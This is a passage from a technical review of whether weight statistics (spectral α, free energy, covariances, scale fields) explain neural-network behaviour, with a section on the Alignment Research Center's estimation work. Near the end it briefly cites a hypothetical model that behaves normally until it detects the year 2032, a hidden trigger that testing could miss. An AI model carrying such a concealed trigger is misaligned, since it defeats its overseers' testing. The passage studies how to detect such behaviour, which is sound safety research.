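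The free energy at its best p also passes, because the ratio A/G does not depend on scale. But both it and α fail if we rescale single neurons instead of whole layers. Suppose the last layer is [[1,0],[0,1]]. We can multiply the outgoing weights of its first input neuron by 3 and divide that neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3. The function stays the same, but the eigenvalues change from 1 and 1 to 9 and 1, so A becomes 5, G becomes 3, and the score rises from 0 to 0.26. We can make the same change in most language models, because they have a learned scale for each channel just before the last layer.

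All of these metrics could still rank models in practice, since ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary rescalings. The theorem rules out a universal threshold for a good score, but scores may correlate with quality among models trained in similar ways.

### Replacing whole layers

To challenge α, Mason-Williams and colleagues needed another way to change a layer without changing what the network does. They used an earlier finding that some layers of a trained network can be reset to their initial weights with little loss of accuracy. Their 100 small networks for recognising handwritten digits each had five hidden layers, and their average accuracy was 96.8 percent. In each network, they replaced one layer at a time, either with its initial weights (a reset) or with new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomising).

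| Layer | Change in accuracy after a reset, in points | Change after re-randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | −86.9 |
| 2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 (output) | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Before the replacement, the average α of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8, inside the range of 2 to 6 that Martin and Mahoney associate with good training. After either kind of replacement, α varied widely and was mostly above 6. However, α cannot be used to tell whether a layer's weights fit the layers around it. This is clearest in the fourth layer, where a reset left the network about 95 percent accurate and new random weights reduced its accuracy to chance, yet α had much the same distribution in both cases.

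The experiment is less conclusive about whether some layers can be reset without changing the function. Mason-Williams and colleagues write that resetting any layer except the first leaves performance almost unchanged, but resetting the second lowers accuracy by 6.3 points and triples the number of errors. Even resetting the fourth raises the number of errors by more than 40 percent and the test loss by 0.32. The reset network agrees with the original on 97 percent of test images, so the function is similar but not the same.

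Experiments on larger models show more clearly that a model can perform almost as well as before even when one of its layers has a very bad α. Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomised each layer ten times in four pretrained models. In GPT2-Large, re-randomising one of the combined query, key and value matrices produced an average α of about 23 but lowered next-token accuracy by only 0.3 points on average, from 43.9 to 43.6 percent. In a vision transformer, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

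Resetting a matrix does more harm in other models. In Pythia-1B, whose initial weights are public, resetting one such attention matrix lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on average, and resetting the first feed-forward matrix of a block lowered it by 14.4 points.

The most prominent evidence in the paper is the rank correlation between the α of a re-randomised layer and the accuracy of the damaged model, which was 0.006 for ResNet34, −0.036 for the vision transformer, −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT2-Large. This comparison does not address the question that Martin and colleagues asked. Every layer in it contains fresh random numbers, so the layer's α depends almost entirely on the shape of the matrix and on chance. The accuracy depends mainly on how much the network relied on the removed weights. No statistic of the new weights could measure that, so a correlation near zero was almost guaranteed.

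α did in fact recognise most of these layers as untrained. Only about one in six of the random 512-by-512 matrices that Mason-Williams and colleagues fitted had an α between 2 and 6, and the average was 11. The small networks have four layers of this size, and all four would fall in the range by chance only about once in 1,300 networks.

The paper also tests whether an α between 2 and 6 predicts that a replaced layer will preserve accuracy. The prediction and the outcome seem to be swapped in the table of results, which lists a false positive rate of 90 percent for GPT-2 even though fewer than 6 percent of its re-randomised matrices of any type had an α in that range. With the two switched back, 44 percent of the replacements with an α in that range preserved accuracy in the small networks, compared with 39 percent of the others. This difference is too small to make α a useful test for single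 layers.

Measures that use data were better at distinguishing the two kinds of replacement. Mason-Williams and colleagues counted how often the neurons of the old and new layers differed in whether they activated on test images. More frequent differences went with lower accuracy, with an average rank correlation of −0.776. This comparison has an advantage over α because it uses both the original trained layer and the data.

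### Training with a chosen spectrum

Controlling α during training tests more directly whether it causes good performance. Mason-Williams and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as USVᵀ, chose singular values that gave a particular α, and trained only the rotations U and V. They trained ten networks in each of three ranges of α (2 to 6, 10 to 12, and 18 to 20), and the three groups performed about equally well.

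The restricted networks all performed much worse than ordinary networks. The group with the highest α reached 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 96.8 percent for ordinary training, so it made about three times as many errors. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the gap to the restriction itself. The experiment shows that a network can reach 90 percent accuracy with almost any α, but α may still be relevant to the last few points, which matter most when ranking good models.

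A second experiment, in the appendix, provides stronger evidence. It started with all the singular values at 1 and varied which parts of the matrices training could change.

| Parts that training could change | Average α at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values only | 10 | 37.2% |
| Rotations only | About 100,000 | 95.5% |
| Everything | 34 | 97.5% |

The enormous α in the second row has no physical meaning, because a power law cannot describe singular values that are all equal. The last row matters most because its networks trained without restrictions and were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones in the first experiment, but their average α was far outside the good range. Their starting point was unusual and the task was easy, but they are healthy networks that a test based on α would reject.

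The results in the same table are hard to reconcile with the free energy score. Equal singular values give the best possible score, yet networks that had to keep them equal made nearly twice as many errors as networks that could change them. The singular values clearly help, although they cannot do much alone.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained 410 networks from a range of initial spectra. Networks that started with an α between about 1 and 3 failed to learn. Those that started above 6 learned well, and their α fell towards the good range of 2 to 6 during training. The final α increased with the initial one, so the researchers propose that trained models usually have an α in this range partly because standard initialisation starts them near it and ordinary training moves them further into it. This would explain why so many good models share the range even if it contributes nothing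 to their quality.

### The state of the dispute

The November 2026 paper appears to have had no published reply by early December. Wilson and colleagues do not cite the workshop version, and the two 2026 papers do not cite each other. Nobody has yet tested the free energy on networks with reset layers.

The two sides have mostly tested different claims. Mason-Williams and colleagues refute the idea that a good α makes a layer good, or that a good layer must have one. We therefore can't tell from α alone whether a layer needs adjusting. Methods that adjust single layers according to α may still work, but each has to be judged by the performance of the resulting model. The claim that α or a norm ranks normally trained models is about correlation, and damaging trained networks does not test it. The best evidence against that claim is in Wilson and colleagues' own comparison, where the older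 metrics failed on newer models.

### Predicting privacy leakage

Researchers have also tried to infer properties other than quality from spectra. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a particular record was in its training data. If a model was trained on medical records, for example, an attack might reveal whose records were used to train it. The strongest attacks require a lot of computation because they involve training many other models for comparison.

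Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, asked whether spectral metrics that take little compute could identify vulnerable models. They trained 44 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a tabular dataset of 58,310 examples with 180 features. They then attacked every network with a method that uses 64 comparison models. The table gives rank correlations with the attack's overall success.

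| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | Volkert |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 |

Stable rank is higher when a matrix's singular values are more even. On CIFAR-10, and by a slight margin on Volkert, it predicted attack success better than the gap between training and test accuracy, which is the usual warning sign for memorisation. The two measures together predicted it better than either alone. On CIFAR-10, stable rank explained 47 percent of the variance in attack success, the gap 43 percent, and both together 71 percent.

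Part of the correlation probably comes from network size. The networks had between 512 and 4,096 neurons per hidden layer, and larger matrices naturally have a higher stable rank. Preen and Smith say that stable rank seems to work mainly as a proxy for a model's capacity. An auditor already knows how wide a network is, so stable rank is useful only if it also helps predict quality among networks of the same shape. The study included only 11 shapes, so its data can't show much about this.

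The results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. A realistic attacker may want to identify a few people with near certainty, so Preen and Smith also measured success when the attack wrongly labels only one in a thousand non-members as members. By this measure, stable rank did not correlate with leakage on CIFAR-10 and correlated negatively on Volkert. The logarithm of the α-norm did better, with correlations of −0.55 and about −0.40, but these are too weak to justify clearing a model for release. Preen and Smith claim no causal link and did not test their fitted predictions on new networks or on a second attack.

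Higher stable rank also correlated with higher test accuracy (0.73 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on Volkert). The more accurate networks in this study therefore often leaked more information about their training data, so a spectrum that suggests high accuracy may also suggest a greater privacy risk.

### What a good score allows a user to infer

A good score is most informative when the models being compared share an architecture and a training recipe, and when the metric has already ranked other models of that kind correctly. Even then, the metric should predict quality better than simple alternatives such as the number of weights. For a single model of unknown origin, a good score is weak evidence of quality. An α between 2 and 6 in nearly every layer suggests that the model has been through ordinary training, but not that it learned the right task. A good free energy doesn't even show that the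 model has been through ordinary training, because a random last layer also gets one.

A bad score is a reason to look further. It may come from a damaged file, an undertrained layer or a layer that the model hardly needs, and only running the model can show which. This is easy for many models. A test with 500 questions measures accuracy with a standard error of about two percentage points, and anyone can write the questions for a language model. Spectral scores are more attractive where direct testing takes a lot of work, as in privacy audits, but there they can only help decide which models to attack first.

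## Judging whether a description explains behaviour

A description of the weights can fit closely, differ from randomness and even help to predict accuracy without explaining why a network gives the outputs it does. To explain behaviour, it has to pass four tests:

- Random baseline: the result must differ from what the same measurement gives on a random network.
- Invariance: it must stay the same when the weights change but the function does not.
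- Sensitivity: it must change when the function changes.
- Prediction: given a stated set of inputs, it must predict the network's outputs.

Researchers often don't compare their results with a random baseline, such as a network with random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of such networks. They compare this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions shown.

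The table applies the four tests to the four levels of description.

| Level | Random baseline | Invariance | Sensitivity | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry distribution | Small difference in most matrices, clear in some query and key matrices | Passes for reordering, fails for rescaling single neurons | Misses any shuffle | Fails |
| Scale fields | Clear difference early in training, not always at the end | Passes only for the combined strength of paired channels | Detects changes in channel strength, misses changes in sign | Fails |
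| Covariance | Clear difference in scattering networks | Passes for reordering after alignment, fails for rescaling | Detects changes in the favoured inputs, misses a rotation of the outputs | Partly passes in wide scattering networks |
| Spectrum | Often a clear difference, but a fitted α alone can mislead | Passes for reordering, fails for rescaling | Misses rotations of inputs or outputs | Fails |

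No level passes all four tests. The identity matrix and the 90-degree rotation in the opening example have the same description at every level, so even all the levels together can fail to detect a change of function. The covariance comes closest, since networks sampled from it classified most images correctly, but they also needed a classifier and rotations fitted to the trained network.

### Editing a frozen checkpoint

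Ding tested invariance and sensitivity directly by editing a small trained language model and measuring its loss without further training. Each edit acted on two matrices that share channels: query and key, value and output, or up and down. If a channel has twice the typical scale in the up matrix and 1.5 times the typical scale in the down matrix, its relative gain is the product, 3.

| | Scale in the up matrix | Scale in the down matrix | Gain |
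|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| After reciprocal rescaling | 1.73 | 1.73 | 3 |
| After flattening the gain | 1.15 | 0.87 | 1 |

Reciprocal rescaling multiplies one side by a number and divides the other by it. In the feed-forward layer this leaves the output unchanged, because the up value only multiplies the gate's output, and the down matrix then cancels the change. Flattening gives every channel the same gain. Ding then restored each matrix's original overall norm. The balanced core, including every sign and position, also stayed the same.

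| Pair of matrices | Loss change, reciprocal rescaling | Loss change, flattened gain, first text sample | Second text sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Rounding error | 0.143 nats | 0.164 nats |
| Value and output | Rounding error | 0.071 nats | 0.084 nats |
| Up and down | Rounding error | 0.010 nats | 0.016 nats |

An increase of 0.143 nats raises perplexity by about 15 percent. The network therefore depends on the relative strengths of its channels, but not on how much of a channel's strength comes from each matrix in a pair.

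Matrix norms fail the invariance test here because reciprocal rescaling generally changes them without changing the function. They also fail the sensitivity test, since flattening changes the function and leaves the norms the same. A norm may still correlate with quality among similar models, but it can't explain an individual model's behaviour.

Any edit of this size might raise the loss, so Ding also changed the channel strengths in random directions. Flattening them in the query and key matrices raised the loss 3.2 to 3.3 times as much as a random edit, relative to the size of the change. In the other pairs, it raised the loss 1.4 to 3.1 times as much.

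Another control shuffled the gains among the channels, with the change scaled down to match the size of the flattening edit. This did 64 to 87 percent as much damage as flattening. However, a shuffle also partly flattens the original profile. For the query and key matrices, that partial flattening plus a random remainder should do about 65 percent as much damage as full flattening, almost exactly what Ding measured. The edits therefore show that unequal gains matter, but they provide no separate evidence that each channel needs its own particular gain.

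These results all come from one checkpoint of one small model, tested on text from its training data. The edits show that channel scales help make this network work. Because the edits preserved the full core, they don't show that the scales alone would account for the network's outputs.

### What averages leave out

The width of a scale field weights all channels equally, but their effects on the loss were very uneven. Flattening only the tenth of query and key channels with the highest gains produced about 80 percent of the full effect. In the up and down matrices, the tenth with the lowest gains mattered most. These channels also changed the most, which explains only part of the difference.

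Averages can also hide single weights, such as the isolated outliers that Ding found in language models. The effect of such a weight depends on the input it multiplies. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs, and one of its weights is 20 times the typical size and multiplies an input 50 times the typical size. Their product is 1,000 times a typical one. The other 4,095 products, with random signs, typically add up to only about 64 times a typical one, so this weight determines the neuron's response. Yet deleting it would change the scale of its row by only about 5 percent and hardly affect k.

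A large weight has little effect when its input is close to zero. Lifar and colleagues removed a few unusually large rows with almost no harm, which shows that large weights are not always important. To find out whether an extreme weight matters, a researcher has to remove it or measure its input.

Covariances can also miss specialised neurons, such as those in ImageNet networks that respond to recognisable things. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and 512 neurons with random weights of variance 1, except that one neuron's weight vector, of ordinary length, points exactly in a meaningful direction. That neuron raises the variance of the layer's weights along that direction from about 1 to about 2. But the variance along any random neuron's own weight vector is also about 2, for the same reason, and the covariance of entirely random weights has a largest eigenvalue of about 4, so the covariance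 doesn't show that the layer has a specialised neuron or which neuron it is.

Rare behaviours are hard to detect even by running the network. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss it 99 percent of the time. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A summary that predicts average accuracy perfectly could miss this change in behaviour. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals should eventually work better than testing it from outside, but in experiments on transformers with one to four layers, the best outside methods did better.

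### When the population is enough

The opposing view is that looking for meaning in single neurons of a wide network is a mistake. Guth and colleagues interpret the eigenvectors of the weight covariance as the learned features and treat the weights of individual neurons as random. In their model, a layer's kernel is an average over its neurons, so removing one neuron out of 512 typically changes the kernel by about 0.2 percent.

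This holds for a particular neuron if a fresh draw from the layer's distribution could serve the same function. In wide scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing every hidden neuron at once with fresh draws reduced accuracy by a fairly small amount. These networks use fixed wavelets, which remove much of the need for specialised neurons. Guth and colleagues find that the Gaussian version can approximately hold for architectures of this kind, which build in prior knowledge and restrict what the weights can learn.

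Single neurons matter more in narrow networks, which have few neurons to average over, and wherever a feature depends on only one or two neurons. If most neurons in a layer are interchangeable and a few are not, a statistical description can be right about most of the layer even though those few matter individually.

### Explanations written for an algorithm

The Alignment Research Center uses prediction as its standard for an explanation. According to its *AlgZoo*, which accompanies a collection of very small trained networks, an explanation of a model is an estimate of the model's loss, deduced from its structure. A person need not be able to read the explanation. The group's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation as a text in some formal language, possibly as long as the network. An algorithm takes the weights, the explanation and an error tolerance ε, and estimates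 the network's average output over a stated distribution of inputs.

The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. With 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of a single output, so an ε of 0.01 takes 10,000 runs. The center's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the network's size, that lets a suitable algorithm estimate the average at least as accurately as sampling in about the same time.

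An explanation could satisfy this version by simply containing the answer. The full version therefore divides the input into two parts. The algorithm has to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen first part, averaging over the second, and a short explanation can't list the answers for all possible first parts.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term the center has not defined formally. Roughly, the algorithm may not assume that the network behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate counts only those hundred outputs unless the network's structure gives a reason to expect the same output on other inputs.

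Understanding the structure could make rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce it once. An algorithm that uses the independence can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

Statistical descriptions of weights are one possible form of explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) proposes finding a structured distribution from which the trained weights could have been randomly drawn. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a fully connected network.) The trained weights would be very unusual as a draw from the initial distribution but typical of the new one. A simple example of such a distribution is a Gaussian rainbow model, which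 consists of a learned covariance plus noise.

The center doubts that the idea works quite as stated, because a network might first compute a scrambled version of its own weights that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Its behaviour would then depend on structure in the scrambled values, which a simple distribution over the weights would not capture.

### What works for wide random networks

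The weights of a network at initialisation are known to be independent Gaussian draws. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed that knowing this is enough to estimate a network's average output over Gaussian inputs more efficiently than sampling does. Their algorithm uses the weights of one particular random network and doesn't run the network.

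A single neuron's average output can be calculated from its weights without sampling inputs. If the neuron has weights 3 and 4 on two independent standard Gaussian inputs, their weighted sum is Gaussian with variance 9 + 16 = 25 and standard deviation 5. The average after ReLU is then 5/√(2π), or about 1.995. Sampling would need about 21,000 inputs to get within 1 percent of this value.

Deeper layers are harder because their inputs are no longer Gaussian. The algorithm describes them with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances. For a Gaussian, all the later cumulants are zero, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The calculation goes layer by layer:

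1. Start with the inputs, which have means of zero and the identity matrix as their covariance.
2. Update the cumulants for the multiplication by the weight matrix, which has an exact formula.
3. Approximate the nonlinear step by a series of polynomials and use it to update the cumulants again, keeping only those up to a chosen order.
4. Repeat for each layer and report the mean of the output.

Knowing the distribution of the weights does not replace knowing the weights. The last layer's weights have a mean of zero, so someone who knew only the distribution would have to guess an average output of zero for every network. The algorithm reads the actual weights and uses their distribution to determine which cumulants are usually small enough to ignore.

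Wu and colleagues compared the methods by their mean squared error over many random networks, for a given number of arithmetic operations. For networks of width n and fixed depth, they proved that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof assumes polynomial nonlinearities and a squared error of at most about 1/n². In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the operations. The Alignment Research Center says the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code for hardware.

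The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much computation as N sampled runs, the algorithm could sometimes estimate a probability 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30 percent. Such an event would usually not occur in N sampled runs.

The algorithm is less accurate for deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order of cumulant the algorithm tracks. In a network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, L/n is 1/64, so each additional order could reduce the error greatly. With 32 hidden layers, L/n is 1/8, and each additional order would help much less.

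The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) invited others to improve on these methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used random networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. The second phase used networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, and allowed enough computation for about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. It closed on 17 October 2026, and final results do not appear to have been published by early December.

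### Why trained networks are harder

The method works at initialisation because the cumulants it drops are small. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones, which is too many to track them all, so an explanation would have to identify which ones the algorithm should track.

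A learned covariance would be the simplest structure to add, but even that causes difficulties. In a related problem, the Alignment Research Center estimated how often a random input falls on the positive side of many random planes at once, which is like estimating how often all the neurons in a layer are active together. In 2025 it had a solution for planes with no preferred direction and for one special kind of covariance, but not for an arbitrary covariance. It also reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the output weights.

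The center plans to build the explanation during training and update it at each step. One reason is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the finished code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If structure could be hidden in a network's weights in the same way, someone who had watched training might still know what that structure was.

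This is still a plan. In a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the center's returning executive director, illustrates how far researchers are from explaining large models. Anyone can measure what share of randomly generated mathematics problems the language model GPT-5.6 solves, but nobody can predict that share by analysing its weights. The director thinks it very likely that such results have explanations in principle, but puts the chance below 50 percent that finding them is not much harder than training the model. The director gives the center about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI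 makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### What very small networks show

Trained networks are hard to explain even when they are tiny. The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The center has spent the most time on a family of networks that take in a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well the center understands it |
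|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Only in part |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the output is a linear function and checked each region. They predicted the error rate correctly with a few operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the method does not extend to the network with 432 parameters.

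The researchers looked there for circuits, small groups of neurons with an identifiable function. Two of the 16 hidden neurons, with values a and b, track the largest number so far. When a new number x arrives, a becomes a + b and b becomes ReLU(x − a − b), using the old values of both.

| New number | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

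The sum is always the largest number so far, as long as at least one has been positive. Three more neurons build on these two. One computes the largest number so far minus the newest, and the other two do the same but each leave one recent number out of the maximum. This account of five neurons is convincing, and it helped the researchers design a larger network by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in the approximations add up. The center could not use the circuits to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately. Identifying real circuits is therefore not enough to pass the prediction test.

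A statistical description would probably do no better, because 16 neurons are too few to treat as a population when several have specific functions. In this sense, it is easier to beat sampling on a wide random network than to explain 432 trained weights, because randomness makes the wide network's behaviour regular.

### Combining statistics with circuits

Circuit research also has difficulties with scale. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models by decomposing them into components. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

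Statistics of the weights could help circuit researchers decide which parts of a network to study. The leading directions of a covariance show which combinations of inputs a layer responds to most strongly. Channels with extreme gains are also good candidates, because editing them had the largest effects. Circuit analysis can then identify the neurons that an average would miss.

Méloux and colleagues argue for testing findings against explicit alternative hypotheses, and sampled networks would also provide a stricter baseline for this than networks with random initial weights, which lack even the right weight scales and covariances. If a network sampled from the fitted covariances does not behave like the trained one, but the same search finds equally convincing circuits in it, those circuits do not explain the trained network's behaviour.

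A researcher could also combine the two approaches within one layer by keeping the neurons of a proposed circuit fixed and replacing the rest with fresh draws from a fitted distribution, aligned to the previous layer. If the behaviour survived, the circuit and the distribution would together be a sufficient description of that layer for that behaviour. If it disappeared, either the distribution was wrong or some neuron outside the circuit had a specific role. For its 432-parameter network, the Alignment Research Center similarly expects to need circuit analysis together with more exhaustive calculation, mostly done by an algorithm.
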